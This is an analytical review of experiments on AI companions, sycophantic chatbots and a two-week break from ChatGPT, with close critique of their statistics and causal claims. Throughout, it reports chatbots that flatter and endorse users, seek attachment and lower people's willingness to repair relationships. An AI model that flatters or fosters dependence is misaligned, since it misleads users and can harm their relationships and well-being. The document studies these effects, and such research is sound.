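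These answers are about the future, and people may not act on them. In the Princeton trial, only 14 of the 65 Replika users who replied to the follow-up had kept using it. A stated interest in companionship can also come from learning what a chatbot can do. Someone who had never thought of discussing a divorce with an AI might try it, find the conversation bearable, and expect to do it again without craving it.

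Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. In the four-week study, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 points against 35.9). But participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking AI than to relationship-avoiding AI, because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. The researchers suspect that they were curious how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% liked the AI less afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other settings.

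### Why the middle dose had the largest effect

Appeal, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a multiplier of 0.5. When the AI was set to full strength, participants liked it less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that claims to have had a childhood, or gushes over a small favour, may remind the user that it is pretending.

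The ratings from the 297 people in the preliminary study make incoherent text an unlikely explanation. The true peak could be at 0.3 or 0.7, because the trial included only one setting between 0 and 1. The belief that AI systems really are conscious instead rose in a straight line with the dose, so a developer can't assume that an AI too effusive to be likeable has no effect on its users.

### What the result for social health rules out

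Compared with a month of relationship-avoiding AI, the effect of a month of relationship-seeking AI on social health, the score that combines loneliness and social contact, is between a worsening of 0.04 SD and an improvement of 0.13 SD (95% confidence interval). Even if the true effect were 0.13 SD, a random user of the warmer versions would have better social health than a random user of the colder ones only about 54% of the time. On the trial's schedule, making a chatbot warmer is therefore not a promising way to improve people's social lives.

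This fits with De Freitas's conclusion that the relief a companion gives is short-lived. De Freitas also objected to the Vancouver study because its chatbot, Sam, may not have remembered earlier conversations. In this trial, 84% of people whose AI had a memory noticed it, but the memory made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health.

An average this close to zero can still be consistent with serious harm to a few users. If one user in 20 lost 0.8 SD of social health and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.04 SD, which is at the edge of the interval.

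Like the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, this comparison has no group without an AI. *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) randomly assigned French adults either to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Loneliness and the number of dinners eaten alone both rose in the AI conversation group relative to the other group. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that the trial was one of the largest of its kind, with 12,365 participants, and that the chatbot group spent less time in person with friends and family. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers about loneliness, though it is harder to see why it would change how many dinners they reported eating alone. The two trials are compatible if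 personal conversations with AI have a negative effect that doesn't depend much on the AI's warmth.

### Comparisons between the two studies

Kirk and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of a month of conversations by comparing the four-week participants with people who had a single session. They recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People who sign up for 20 sessions may be lonelier, more curious about AI or more in need of money than people who sign up for one. Goodbyes were more common after four weeks than after a single session (44% against 28%), perhaps because participants grew attached, or because people who complete a month of daily tasks are more likely to say goodbye anyway.

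In the four-week study, people randomly assigned to talk about personal concerns ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics (−0.09 SD, interval −0.17 to −0.02). The random assignment makes this difference sound, but it can't show whether personal conversations worsened emotional health or political ones improved it.

People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-session participants (by 0.16 SD), while those who discussed personal concerns had about the same. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the personal conversations probably took time people could have spent on something better for them. This follows only if taking part in a daily study doesn't itself affect emotional health. If the routine, the pay and the weekly surveys raised everyone's emotional health by 0.1 SD, most of the politics group's benefit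 would have come from taking part, and the personal conversations would have done enough harm to cancel that 0.1 SD gain. Including a group that completed the same daily tasks without talking to an AI would have separated the effect of the conversations from the effect of taking part.

### One extra "dependency" profile for every 20 people

The averages for liking and wanting could come from different people, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how each person's ratings changed over the month.

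| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% ("healthy satiation") |
| Liking fell | 23.4% ("dependency formation") | 19.1% |

The researchers estimate that for every 20 people who talk to relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more will fit the dependency profile. They estimate one more for every 12 people who discuss personal topics with relationship-seeking AI instead of politics with relationship-avoiding AI. Epidemiologists call this measure the number needed to harm. It is the inverse of the difference in risk, so 20 means a difference of five percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.32, that difference implies that about 26% of people with relationship-seeking AI fitted the profile, compared with about 21% of people with relationship-avoiding AI.

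The estimate is imprecise. Judging by its *p*-value (0.012 in a one-sided test), the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 percentage points, or from one extra case in 150 people to one in 11.

The measure is too weak to justify the profile's name. Suppose Marta takes part and rates her sadness on the four Fridays at 10, 12, 9 and 14 out of 100, while her rating of the AI falls from 85 to 83. She fits the profile because her wanting has risen and her liking has fallen, but these small changes don't show that she is dependent. Clinicians look for lost control, or for use that continues despite damage to someone's work or family, and the profile includes neither. About a fifth of the people whose AI didn't seek a relationship also fitted the profile. Some of their sadness on the last Friday may have been about the study ending, since 93% of participants said they enjoyed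 it.

The percentages in the table also don't suggest that wanting rose while liking fell unusually often. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants, and liking fell in 42.5%. If the two changes were unrelated, 29% of participants (0.682 × 0.425) would show both, but only 23.4% did, so liking and wanting still tended to move together in most people. There is stronger evidence that relationship-seeking AI shifted the balance between them. In a separate analysis of how far each person's wanting outpaced their liking, the companionship conditions produced differences of 0.44 to 0.65 SD. Feeling sadder to stop while liking the conversations less may be an early warning of dependence in some people. To test this, researchers would have to follow participants after the schedule ended and see who could not stop using the AI.

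In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a speaker from the UK AI Security Institute described the result as "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress". The trial did find that people with more separation distress wanted more AI companionship in future, but that is a correlation between two feelings. In a loop, people who wanted more companionship would use the AI more, which would make them want it even more. The trial could not show this because participants had one scheduled conversation a day, however much they wanted another.

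### Were lonely people affected more?

The trial also provides some evidence on whether companions affect isolated people differently, which the surveys of existing users could not settle. For each standard deviation of poorer social health at the start, participants found the AI 2.9 points less engaging but ended up 3.2 points more interested in future AI companionship. This pattern resembles wanting something without liking it, but it held whichever AI participants had, and their social health was not randomly assigned.

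Kirk and colleagues tested whether companionship affected some people more than others by checking whether the combined effect of relationship-seeking AI and personal topics varied with participants' characteristics. None of the 104 tests was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is evidence against large differences between groups, but the trial could easily have missed modest ones, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting one effect.

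### The trend across 100 models

Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to find out where ordinary chatbots fall on the scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated how relationship-seeking each reply was from 1 to 10. The ratings rose by 0.95 points with each later year of release. Recent models clustered around a rating equivalent to a multiplier of 0.3, close to the 0.5 at which attachment peaked in the trial.

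In an earlier test on a similar scale, raising the multiplier by 1 added 2.39 points, so 0.95 points corresponds to about 0.4 on the multiplier. At that pace, the typical model would have passed 0.5 within about six months. But if developers are following what users like, the rise should slow near the setting users liked most, which was below the strongest one.

Newer results give reason for caution about the size of the trend, 0.95 points a year, because that figure comes from one AI judge. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models available in April 2026. Another AI played a user who grew more and more attached in conversations of up to 12 turns, and two AI judges scored how far each model went along with the attachment. The judges ranked the models almost identically, but the highest score was 7.1 times the lowest according to one judge and 2.4 times according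 to the other. An AI judge can therefore rank models by warmth reliably without reliably measuring how much they differ.

Singh and colleagues also found much larger differences between developers than between models from the same developer. Anthropic's two Claude models reinforced attachment least, and Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models reinforced it most. The newer Gemini model scored about the same as the older one (0.82 and 0.80), and the newer Grok model scored lower than its predecessor (0.82 and 0.99). Four models are too few to show that the rise has stopped. But with differences this large between developers, an average across many models can also rise because more of the recent ones come from developers that favour a warm style. The regression by Kirk and colleagues did not control for the developer.

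### Training on first impressions

Kirk and colleagues think models have become more relationship-seeking because of how developers train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's preferences between replies. They usually collect these preferences within a single interaction, when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. A model trained this way will learn to make a good first impression, even if people would later have been just as happy with a plainer model.

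Suppose users rate a warm model at 70 after the first session and 0.3 points lower after each later one, while a plain model starts at 62 and gains 0.1 points per session. The gap of 8 points narrows by 0.4 each time and is gone by the twenty-first session. Over the first 20 sessions, the warm model's average advantage is 4.2 points, so a developer who relies on first-session ratings would overestimate it by a factor of almost two. (The numbers are made up, but both changes are in the direction that the trial found.)

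The trial supports the part of this argument about changing preferences. It did not compare models trained on early ratings with models trained on late ones, so it can't show how much of the trend comes from the timing of the feedback. Developers may also make their models warmer on purpose because they expect warmth to sell.

The participants were also paid to come back, as Kirk and colleagues point out. Without payment, someone who finds a plain chatbot dull at first may quit before the fourth week, when they would have come to like it. A developer could learn more by asking users about a model after a month, including those who had left. Counting how many return would not be enough, because people also return to things they want but no longer enjoy.

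## Three weeks of advice from an AI that agrees

The trial by Kirk and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to isolate agreement in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, published in May 2026. They compared versions of one model whose instructions were the same on tone and differed only on how to treat the user's views.

### One model, three ways of responding

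All the versions ran on GPT-4o. The researchers gave the sycophantic version a system prompt (instructions a model receives before the conversation starts) telling it to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version had no instructions on whether to agree. Because chatbots tend to agree with people even without being told to, a second call to a model removed any validating language from its replies. The challenging version, used in two of the studies, had the neutral version's system prompt plus a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions.

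Suppose Marta, from the earlier example, says she has decided to stop covering for a colleague who is often late. The sycophantic version might tell her she is right to protect her time. The neutral version might set out what she would gain and lose, and the challenging one might ask whether the colleague knows it bothers her.

Ordinary GPT-4o is more agreeable than the neutral version but less so than the sycophantic one, so the studies probably overstate what a typical user would gain from a less agreeable model. The editing step may also have removed ordinary sympathy, such as "That sounds exhausting," which validates a feeling without endorsing a decision. If so, the versions differed in warmth as well as agreement.

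### What people want from a friend, and what the AI supplied

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or the neutral version of the AI and rated the support they got. The table gives the differences in both studies as Cohen's *d*.

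| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from an AI | Supplied more by sycophantic than by neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about next steps) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

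The sycophantic version therefore gave more emotional support, which is what people mainly want from friends and family, and its information was no more useful. But the second study compared two chatbots, so it can't show that the sycophantic one gave as much emotional support as a friend would have.

In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally go to for advice, talked to one of the two versions, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to work harder to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18, *p* = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). Both differences were slightly larger when the person they named was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

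With groups of this size, the 95% interval for the difference in expected effort runs from about 0.02 to 0.34 SD, so the difference could be trivial. The participants never had the conversation they were predicting, so Marta might expect talking to her sister to be hard work and then find that her sister understands at once. The feeling of having talked enough is closer to displacement, because it might keep Marta from ringing her sister at all.

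### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The fourth study was the longest. The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults and randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The analysis includes 1,364 of them. People with an AI had four conversations a week for three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list of 16. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

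Three of the four main outcomes did not differ significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People in both groups felt about equally well understood by others (*d* = −0.08, *p* = 0.30) and scored about the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong (*d* = 0.01). The sycophantic group also did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person (*d* = 0.06) or to people they knew (*d* = 0.11, *p* = 0.08). PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that did find inflated self-ratings, but the participants in those experiments had discussed political issues such as gun control.

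The fourth main outcome was whether people would rather take a personal problem to their assigned AI or to someone close to them. The sycophantic version narrowed the gap between the two by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted, whereas we would expect it to grow if each conversation pulled people a little further from their friends. In separate mediation analyses, feeling understood by the AI accounted for 59% of the difference, finding it helpful for 48%, and good mood for 34%. These shares add up to 141%, so they must overlap.

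The paper's title refers to its result on satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the group using the sycophantic AI and 5.70 in the group using the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). The difference is the same as if about one person in five had answered one point lower. Group sizes of about 340 imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35 SD. Both groups were fairly satisfied, with averages well above the scale's midpoint of 4. They reported spending almost the same amount of time with others (*d* = −0.03), although a difference of 0.1 SD in either direction would also fit the data.

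Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, which the researchers registered in advance but did not name as one of their main tests. They corrected its *p*-value (0.022) for comparisons between several groups, but they don't seem to have corrected it for the trial's many outcomes. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The topics also made an effect more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues based all 16 on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could do harm. This is a sensible way to test whether sycophancy can affect people at all, but it is weaker evidence of how much sycophancy affects someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes and cover letters.

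### Harm from agreement, or a benefit of neutrality?

A difference between two groups of chatbot users doesn't show that anyone became less satisfied with their social life. If people without an AI had averaged 5.70, the sycophantic version would have lowered satisfaction and the neutral one would have had no effect. If they had averaged 5.51, the sycophantic version would have had no effect and the neutral one would have raised satisfaction, perhaps by helping people see the other side of an argument. If they had averaged 5.60, the sycophantic version would have lowered satisfaction and the neutral one would have raised it.

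The article gives no satisfaction score for the group without an AI. It lists satisfaction among the measures taken after sessions or each week, but this group answered only the first and last surveys, so a comparison could use the final survey at most. Without that comparison, the article's conclusion that sycophantic AI leaves people less satisfied holds only relative to a neutral AI.

Even with a score for the no-AI group, comparing it with the AI groups would be harder to interpret than comparing the chatbots with each other. The no-AI group had no task between its two surveys, so a difference might come from the AI groups' routine of reflecting on a personal problem every other day. Dropout also differed, with 15.7% of participants in the AI groups failing to complete all 12 sessions and 10% of the no-AI group missing one of its two surveys. The article reports no significant difference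 in dropout between conditions, but its test statistic and *p*-value match a test of three groups, presumably the three with an AI.

The missing baseline matters most to someone deciding whether to discuss their marriage with a chatbot at all. The French trial of daily personal conversations with AI suggests that doing so could be worse than not doing so.

### Did the AI raise people's expectations?

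Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge each other. Friends misunderstand, interrupt and have problems of their own, so their company may come to seem less satisfying.

This explanation fits the extra effort that people expected in the third study, and the finding that satisfaction was lower although time together was not. The null result on feeling understood by others does not support it, because that rating should have been among the first to fall if people had started to hold friends to a higher standard of understanding. The estimate was slightly negative, though, and the trial could have missed a small decline.

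The researchers' main evidence for the mechanism is a mediation analysis. People in the neutral group felt better understood by others than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction fell because the AI came closer to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did.

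The same pattern can arise when feeling understood by the AI has no effect on satisfaction. Let *H* be how well someone feels understood by other people and *A* how well they feel understood by the AI. The gap is then *H* − *A*. Assume that *H* and *A* are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and satisfaction is *H* plus random noise.

1. **The link from gap to satisfaction.** The covariance of satisfaction with the gap is 1, because they share *H*. The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 = 2. The slope is therefore 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.
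2. **The effect of the AI on the gap.** If a sycophantic AI raises *A* by 0.4, the gap shrinks by 0.4.
3. **The indirect effect.** Multiplying the two gives −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2.

Although satisfaction never changed, the analysis would estimate that the narrower gap had lowered it by 0.2 points and that a direct effect had raised it by 0.2. The false link arises because the gap includes how understood people feel by their friends, and people who feel understood are also satisfied with those friends. In the trial, the indirect effect was −0.079 and the gap differed by 0.43 points, so the slope between the gap and satisfaction was only about 0.18. Overlap between two questions about the same friends could easily produce a slope that small. The explanation for the difference in satisfaction between the randomized groups depends on this analysis, though the difference itself doesn't.

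A simpler possibility is that some interactions got worse. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the shift as perceptual rather than behavioural because people spent as much time with others as before. But a supper spent arguing can last as long as a pleasant one. If the AI encourages Marta to stop covering for her colleague without warning him, their next meal may be tense, and she would then rate it lower without expecting any more of him than before. This is plausible because a content analysis found the advice in the sycophantic condition less considerate of others and more focused on the user, and people in that condition were keener to act on it.

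The researchers tested a related explanation, that people think worse of the person they are in conflict with after a sycophantic chat. In an additional study with 1,099 participants, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than one with the neutral version did. This is decent evidence against a large effect from one chat, but it doesn't show what happens after twelve.

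Asking the friends as well would make these explanations easier to tell apart. If Marta's expectations have risen, her colleague should find their suppers as pleasant as ever, but if her behaviour has changed, he should notice.

### One conversation about a real conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found larger effects after a single conversation. It shares two authors with the three-week trial. The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On 7-point scales, people whose AI endorsed them felt 1.03 points more in the right than those whose AI disapproved (95% interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour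 (0.22 to 0.75).

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read either an endorsing or a disapproving reply, then answered the same questions. Willingness to repair the relationship was more than a point lower among those who read the endorsing reply. The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person but did not send, which are closer to behaviour than ratings are. In these letters, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the endorsing one.

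Cheng and colleagues found the same effect when they told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted and liked the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A friend who always took Marta's side would presumably do the same damage, but most people can't consult such a friend at any hour.

Chatbots also take the user's side more often than people do. Cheng and colleagues report that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure appears to be an average of three differences in percentage points: 48 for general requests for advice, 51 for the Reddit disputes and 47 for descriptions of harmful acts. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the general requests, so the models' rate would be about 87%, more than twice as high. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the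 researchers' reply to a letter about the paper, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and, like the three-week trial, had no neutral version. Endorsement may have made people less willing to apologize, or disapproval may have made them more willing. The second possibility would explain why Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared sycophantic AI with neutral AI, found no change in blame or perspective-taking. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. If neutral replies do come across as approval, a developer who wants users to reconsider their part in a quarrel would have to make the chatbot raise the other person's side.

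More willingness to apologize isn't always better, either. A crowd had already judged the poster to be at fault in the Reddit disputes, but nobody knew who was at fault in the live chats, and some participants may have been right to stand firm.

Sycophantic advice can even bring people closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice across 30 decision environments. The advice tended to favour whatever people were already inclined to do, but it still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Their explanation is that users learn from the advice and, on average, discount the flattery, but still react when a reply is more flattering than usual. Both findings could then hold for personal conflicts. Consulting a chatbot might help two friends see a quarrel more alike than consulting nobody would, and a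 less sycophantic chatbot might help them more.

### Advice that people follow

Sycophantic advice matters more if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. Among those who had discussed relationships, the figure was about 70%.

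In the control group, where people had only talked about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed advice, because the chatbot offered suggestions there too. Minor advice, such as trying a new recipe, is easier to report following than advice to confront a brother, and nobody checked what participants had done. Still, more than 60% reported following even the advice that a language model had rated as high-stakes.

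Following the AI's advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group (−0.09, interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02, interval −0.07 to 0.04). People who followed advice did improve more than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may already be more motivated or doing better.

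The trial measured well-being by combining scores from questionnaires on subjects such as depression, anxiety and mood, so we can learn little from it about relationships in particular. If Marta apologizes to a friend on a chatbot's advice, she might save the friendship without feeling any less anxious. And since everyone in the trial talked to an AI, we can't tell whether talking to a sister about the problem would have helped more.

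Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model rate how sycophantic each conversation was. Overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, flattery and validation-seeking did predict it, but people who seek validation may differ in other ways from people who don't. The study did not randomize sycophancy, so it can't show whether agreement makes advice more persuasive.

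### Why people choose the version that agrees

In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, unlabeled and in random order, and pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often said it was the most objective.

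Nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two, and each trial conversation lasted only three turns. Kirk and colleagues found that the initial appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded over a month, so the preference for the sycophantic version might fade too. The three-week trial gives some reason to doubt that, because participants felt slightly better understood by their AI as the weeks went by, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it declined. The topics may explain the difference, since half the participants in that trial had to discuss government policy, while everyone in the three-week trial chose a personal problem.

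People may also care more about avoiding coldness than about getting praise. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of an AI in everyday tasks, including an objective one, an unmodified one and two with different degrees of sycophancy. Users were least satisfied with the objective version (3.76 on average) and most satisfied with the unmodified one (4.41). This suggests that developers could leave out extra flattery without making users less satisfied, but that removing all validation would make them less satisfied.

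A friendly tone doesn't seem to make up for disagreement. In one of their Reddit experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how highly people rated the reply or whether they would return to the AI. Participants rated endorsing replies higher than disapproving ones, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to return to the AI that had endorsed them. Many also described the endorsing AI as "objective" or "fair".

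## An experiment that took AI assistants away for two weeks

In most of the trials so far, researchers gave people a chatbot or changed how one behaved, and most of the conversations were personal. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI assistants away from people who already used them, mainly for work. According to the study's lead author, Dora Zhao, quoted in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), many researchers had studied what happens when people start using AI, but assistants had become common enough that her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

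### Blocking, payment and the one-day control group

The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users, of whom 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Participants also had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and Chrome as their main browser. Of the 1,250 people who met every criterion, 625 took part, between May and July 2026. About 85% said productivity was their most frequent use of AI. According to Dolan, only 3.2% of their past chats were about relationships or personal reflection.

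Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to go without them for one day. They first grouped participants by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, so that the two conditions would match on both.

All participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which let it detect ChatGPT use on any device. It had no such check for other assistants, so the researchers would learn that someone had used Gemini on their phone only if that person told them. Because the extension blocked web addresses, it also couldn't remove AI summaries from search results without blocking the search engine.

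Participants could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys. Those in the two-week group got another $80 if they kept to the break, and those in the one-day group got $5.71, the same rate per day.

Dolan explains that the researchers gave the control group a one-day pause both to disguise the purpose of the study and to keep dropout similar in the two groups. Dropout was still much higher in the control group, possibly because a control participant could earn about $28 in total and a treatment participant about $102.

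### Less loneliness and more company

Loneliness fell in both groups, but it fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (regression coefficient β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03). Over the same two weeks, people in this group interacted with more people in person and spent more time socializing than the control group. Both differences were statistically significant.

The results for contact with other people matter more than the result for loneliness, because they best distinguish displacement from stimulation. If assistants mainly freed up time for friends, taking them away should have reduced the time people spent with others, but that time increased. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, time with others hardly differed between groups, but both groups had a chatbot, so the trial did not test the effect of going without one.

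Two weeks after the break ended, when everyone could use AI again, the treatment group was still less lonely than the control group (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02). This estimate is larger than the one during the break, but the two are compatible with a constant effect. The *p*-values imply overlapping 95% intervals of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD for the reduction in loneliness during the break and 0.03 to 0.29 SD for the later one.

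Zhao and colleagues found that the treatment group was still using AI less at the follow-up. The remaining difference in loneliness could come from lower use, from habits people formed during the break, such as a regular lunch with a colleague, or from both. The result therefore doesn't show that a short break has a lasting effect on people who return to their earlier level of AI use.

At the follow-up, the groups did not differ significantly in emotional state (β = 0.08, *p* = 0.29) or in the study's other measures of psychological well-being (β = 0.07, *p* = 0.32).

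### How solid is a difference of 0.10?

Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.30 SD and found one a third as large. That alone doesn't make the result a fluke, since the *p*-value already accounts for sample size. They also measured loneliness five times between the start of the study and the end of the break, which made their estimate more precise than a single questionnaire would have.

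The more serious problem is that imprecise studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The reported *p*-value implies a standard error of about 0.046, so an estimate had to exceed 0.09 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about one in five such experiments would find a significant result, and each of those would estimate the effect at 1.8 times its true size or more. The true reduction in loneliness is therefore more likely to be below 0.10 SD than the published figure suggests.

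The researchers named four primary outcomes: loneliness, emotional state, subjective well-being, and how well people's basic psychological needs were met. A strict correction for four tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0125 for statistical significance. Neither loneliness result would meet that threshold, unless the published *p*-values are already corrected.

The main analysis also differs from the researchers' preregistered plan. They had planned to compare the groups' loneliness in the final survey, adjusting for loneliness at the start. Instead, they used a mixed-effects model, which includes every survey, and also adjusted for demographic characteristics such as age. Both changes are reasonable, and the researchers disclose them. They also report a version of the planned analysis, weighted to correct for dropout, with estimates "similar in magnitude and direction".

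The choice of model makes little difference to the estimated size of the headline result, but it might decide whether that result is statistically significant, because a comparison based on one final survey is usually less precise. If answers were only as stable as those of the Chinese pupils who took the short loneliness scale twice (a correlation of 0.67), the interval for 500 people would extend about 0.13 SD either side of the estimate, and a difference of 0.10 SD would not be significant. The same difference would be significant if the correlation were 0.86 or more.

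Dropout could also have biased the result. Suppose some people in both groups had a busy and sociable June. Those in the control group had little money at stake and stopped answering surveys, while those in the treatment group kept answering for the $80. The control group's final average would then leave out some of the people whose loneliness had fallen most, and the break's effect on loneliness would look better than it was.

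About 26% of the control group is missing from the final survey. For this bias to explain the whole 0.10 SD effect, the missing participants' loneliness would have to have fallen about 0.39 SD (0.10 ÷ 0.26) more than that of the control participants who stayed. This assumes that people who left the treatment group were like those who stayed in it. A gap that wide seems unlikely, but half of it would halve the effect.

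### Who kept to the break

Of the people who completed the final survey, 81% of the treatment group and 92% of the control group kept to their assigned break. Zhao and colleagues counted people as having broken it if they sent even one ChatGPT message during that time or admitted using another assistant.

Correcting for these lapses can't make the effect large. If the 19% who broke the rules got no benefit, the effect on everyone else would be 0.10 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.12 SD. Most of them probably got some benefit, which would lower this estimate, since someone who first used AI on day nine had still gone eight days without it. Undetected use of other assistants would raise the estimate, but even if only half the group had abstained, it would be 0.20 SD.

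A larger distortion comes from who agreed to take part. Nearly two thirds of the people screened would not give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment can't show whether a break would bring them closer to others or leave them without support.

### What participants expected

Participants knew they were abstaining, and a difference this small could arise if only a few of them understated their loneliness. If one in five people in the two-week group understated it by 0.5 SD, the group's average score would fall by 0.10 SD.

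Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. People who wanted to give the expected answer would probably have reported better moods as well, but reported mood did not clearly improve at the follow-up. The number of people someone met that day is also harder to distort than a report of a feeling.

Expectations can also change what people do. Suppose Marta, from the earlier example, is told to go two weeks without AI and decides to use the time to see more people. She rings her sister, invites her colleague to supper and feels less lonely. She reports this honestly, but the change is partly due to her decision, and she might have made the same decision if told to give up television for two weeks. Some participants did write that they had turned their attention towards other people during the break.

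A different control group would help separate the two. Researchers could pay one group $80 to give up AI and another group $80 to give up something equally familiar, such as streaming video, for the same two weeks. Giving up video would free time for friends, so it wouldn't be a neutral comparison. But if socializing increased equally in both groups, the absence of AI would no longer be the obvious explanation. Equal pay would probably also even out dropout between the groups.

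An OpenAI research grant helped pay the participants. The researchers say they chose to study ChatGPT before they received the money, and that OpenAI had no say in the design or the decision to publish. OpenAI is also unlikely to have wanted this finding.

### Asking a person instead

Zhao and colleagues think losing AI assistants made people less lonely because people used to turn to each other for help with tasks like writing emails and finding recipes. Choosing a product or looking for ideas at work gives people a reason to talk, even though neither is a social activity. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues during the break, when they would normally have asked an AI. The researchers also cite evidence that even minimal interactions can improve people's mood and sense of belonging.

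If this is right, an assistant can displace human contact without acting like a friend. Most research on displacement has been about time, such as an evening online replacing an evening with friends. Here the assistant removes the reason for the conversation, even if it answers in ten seconds.

The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it. Participants gave their accounts in response to questions about how their social interactions had changed, and people asked to explain a change will usually find an explanation. In an exploratory mediation analysis, socializing and satisfaction with social life statistically accounted for part of the fall in loneliness, but the experiment didn't randomize either one. A stronger test would be to ask both groups every day whom they had turned to for help. If the explanation is correct, the extra contact should be mostly requests for help,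 and people who live alone and work from home should benefit less because they have fewer people nearby to ask.

Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, tested more directly the link between AI and asking for help. They gave 248 office workers and other knowledge workers about ten short descriptions of work situations each, and varied whether the worker in the situation used AI. Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. They rated themselves less likely to ask when the work involved AI, especially for brainstorming, and felt less connected to the colleague.

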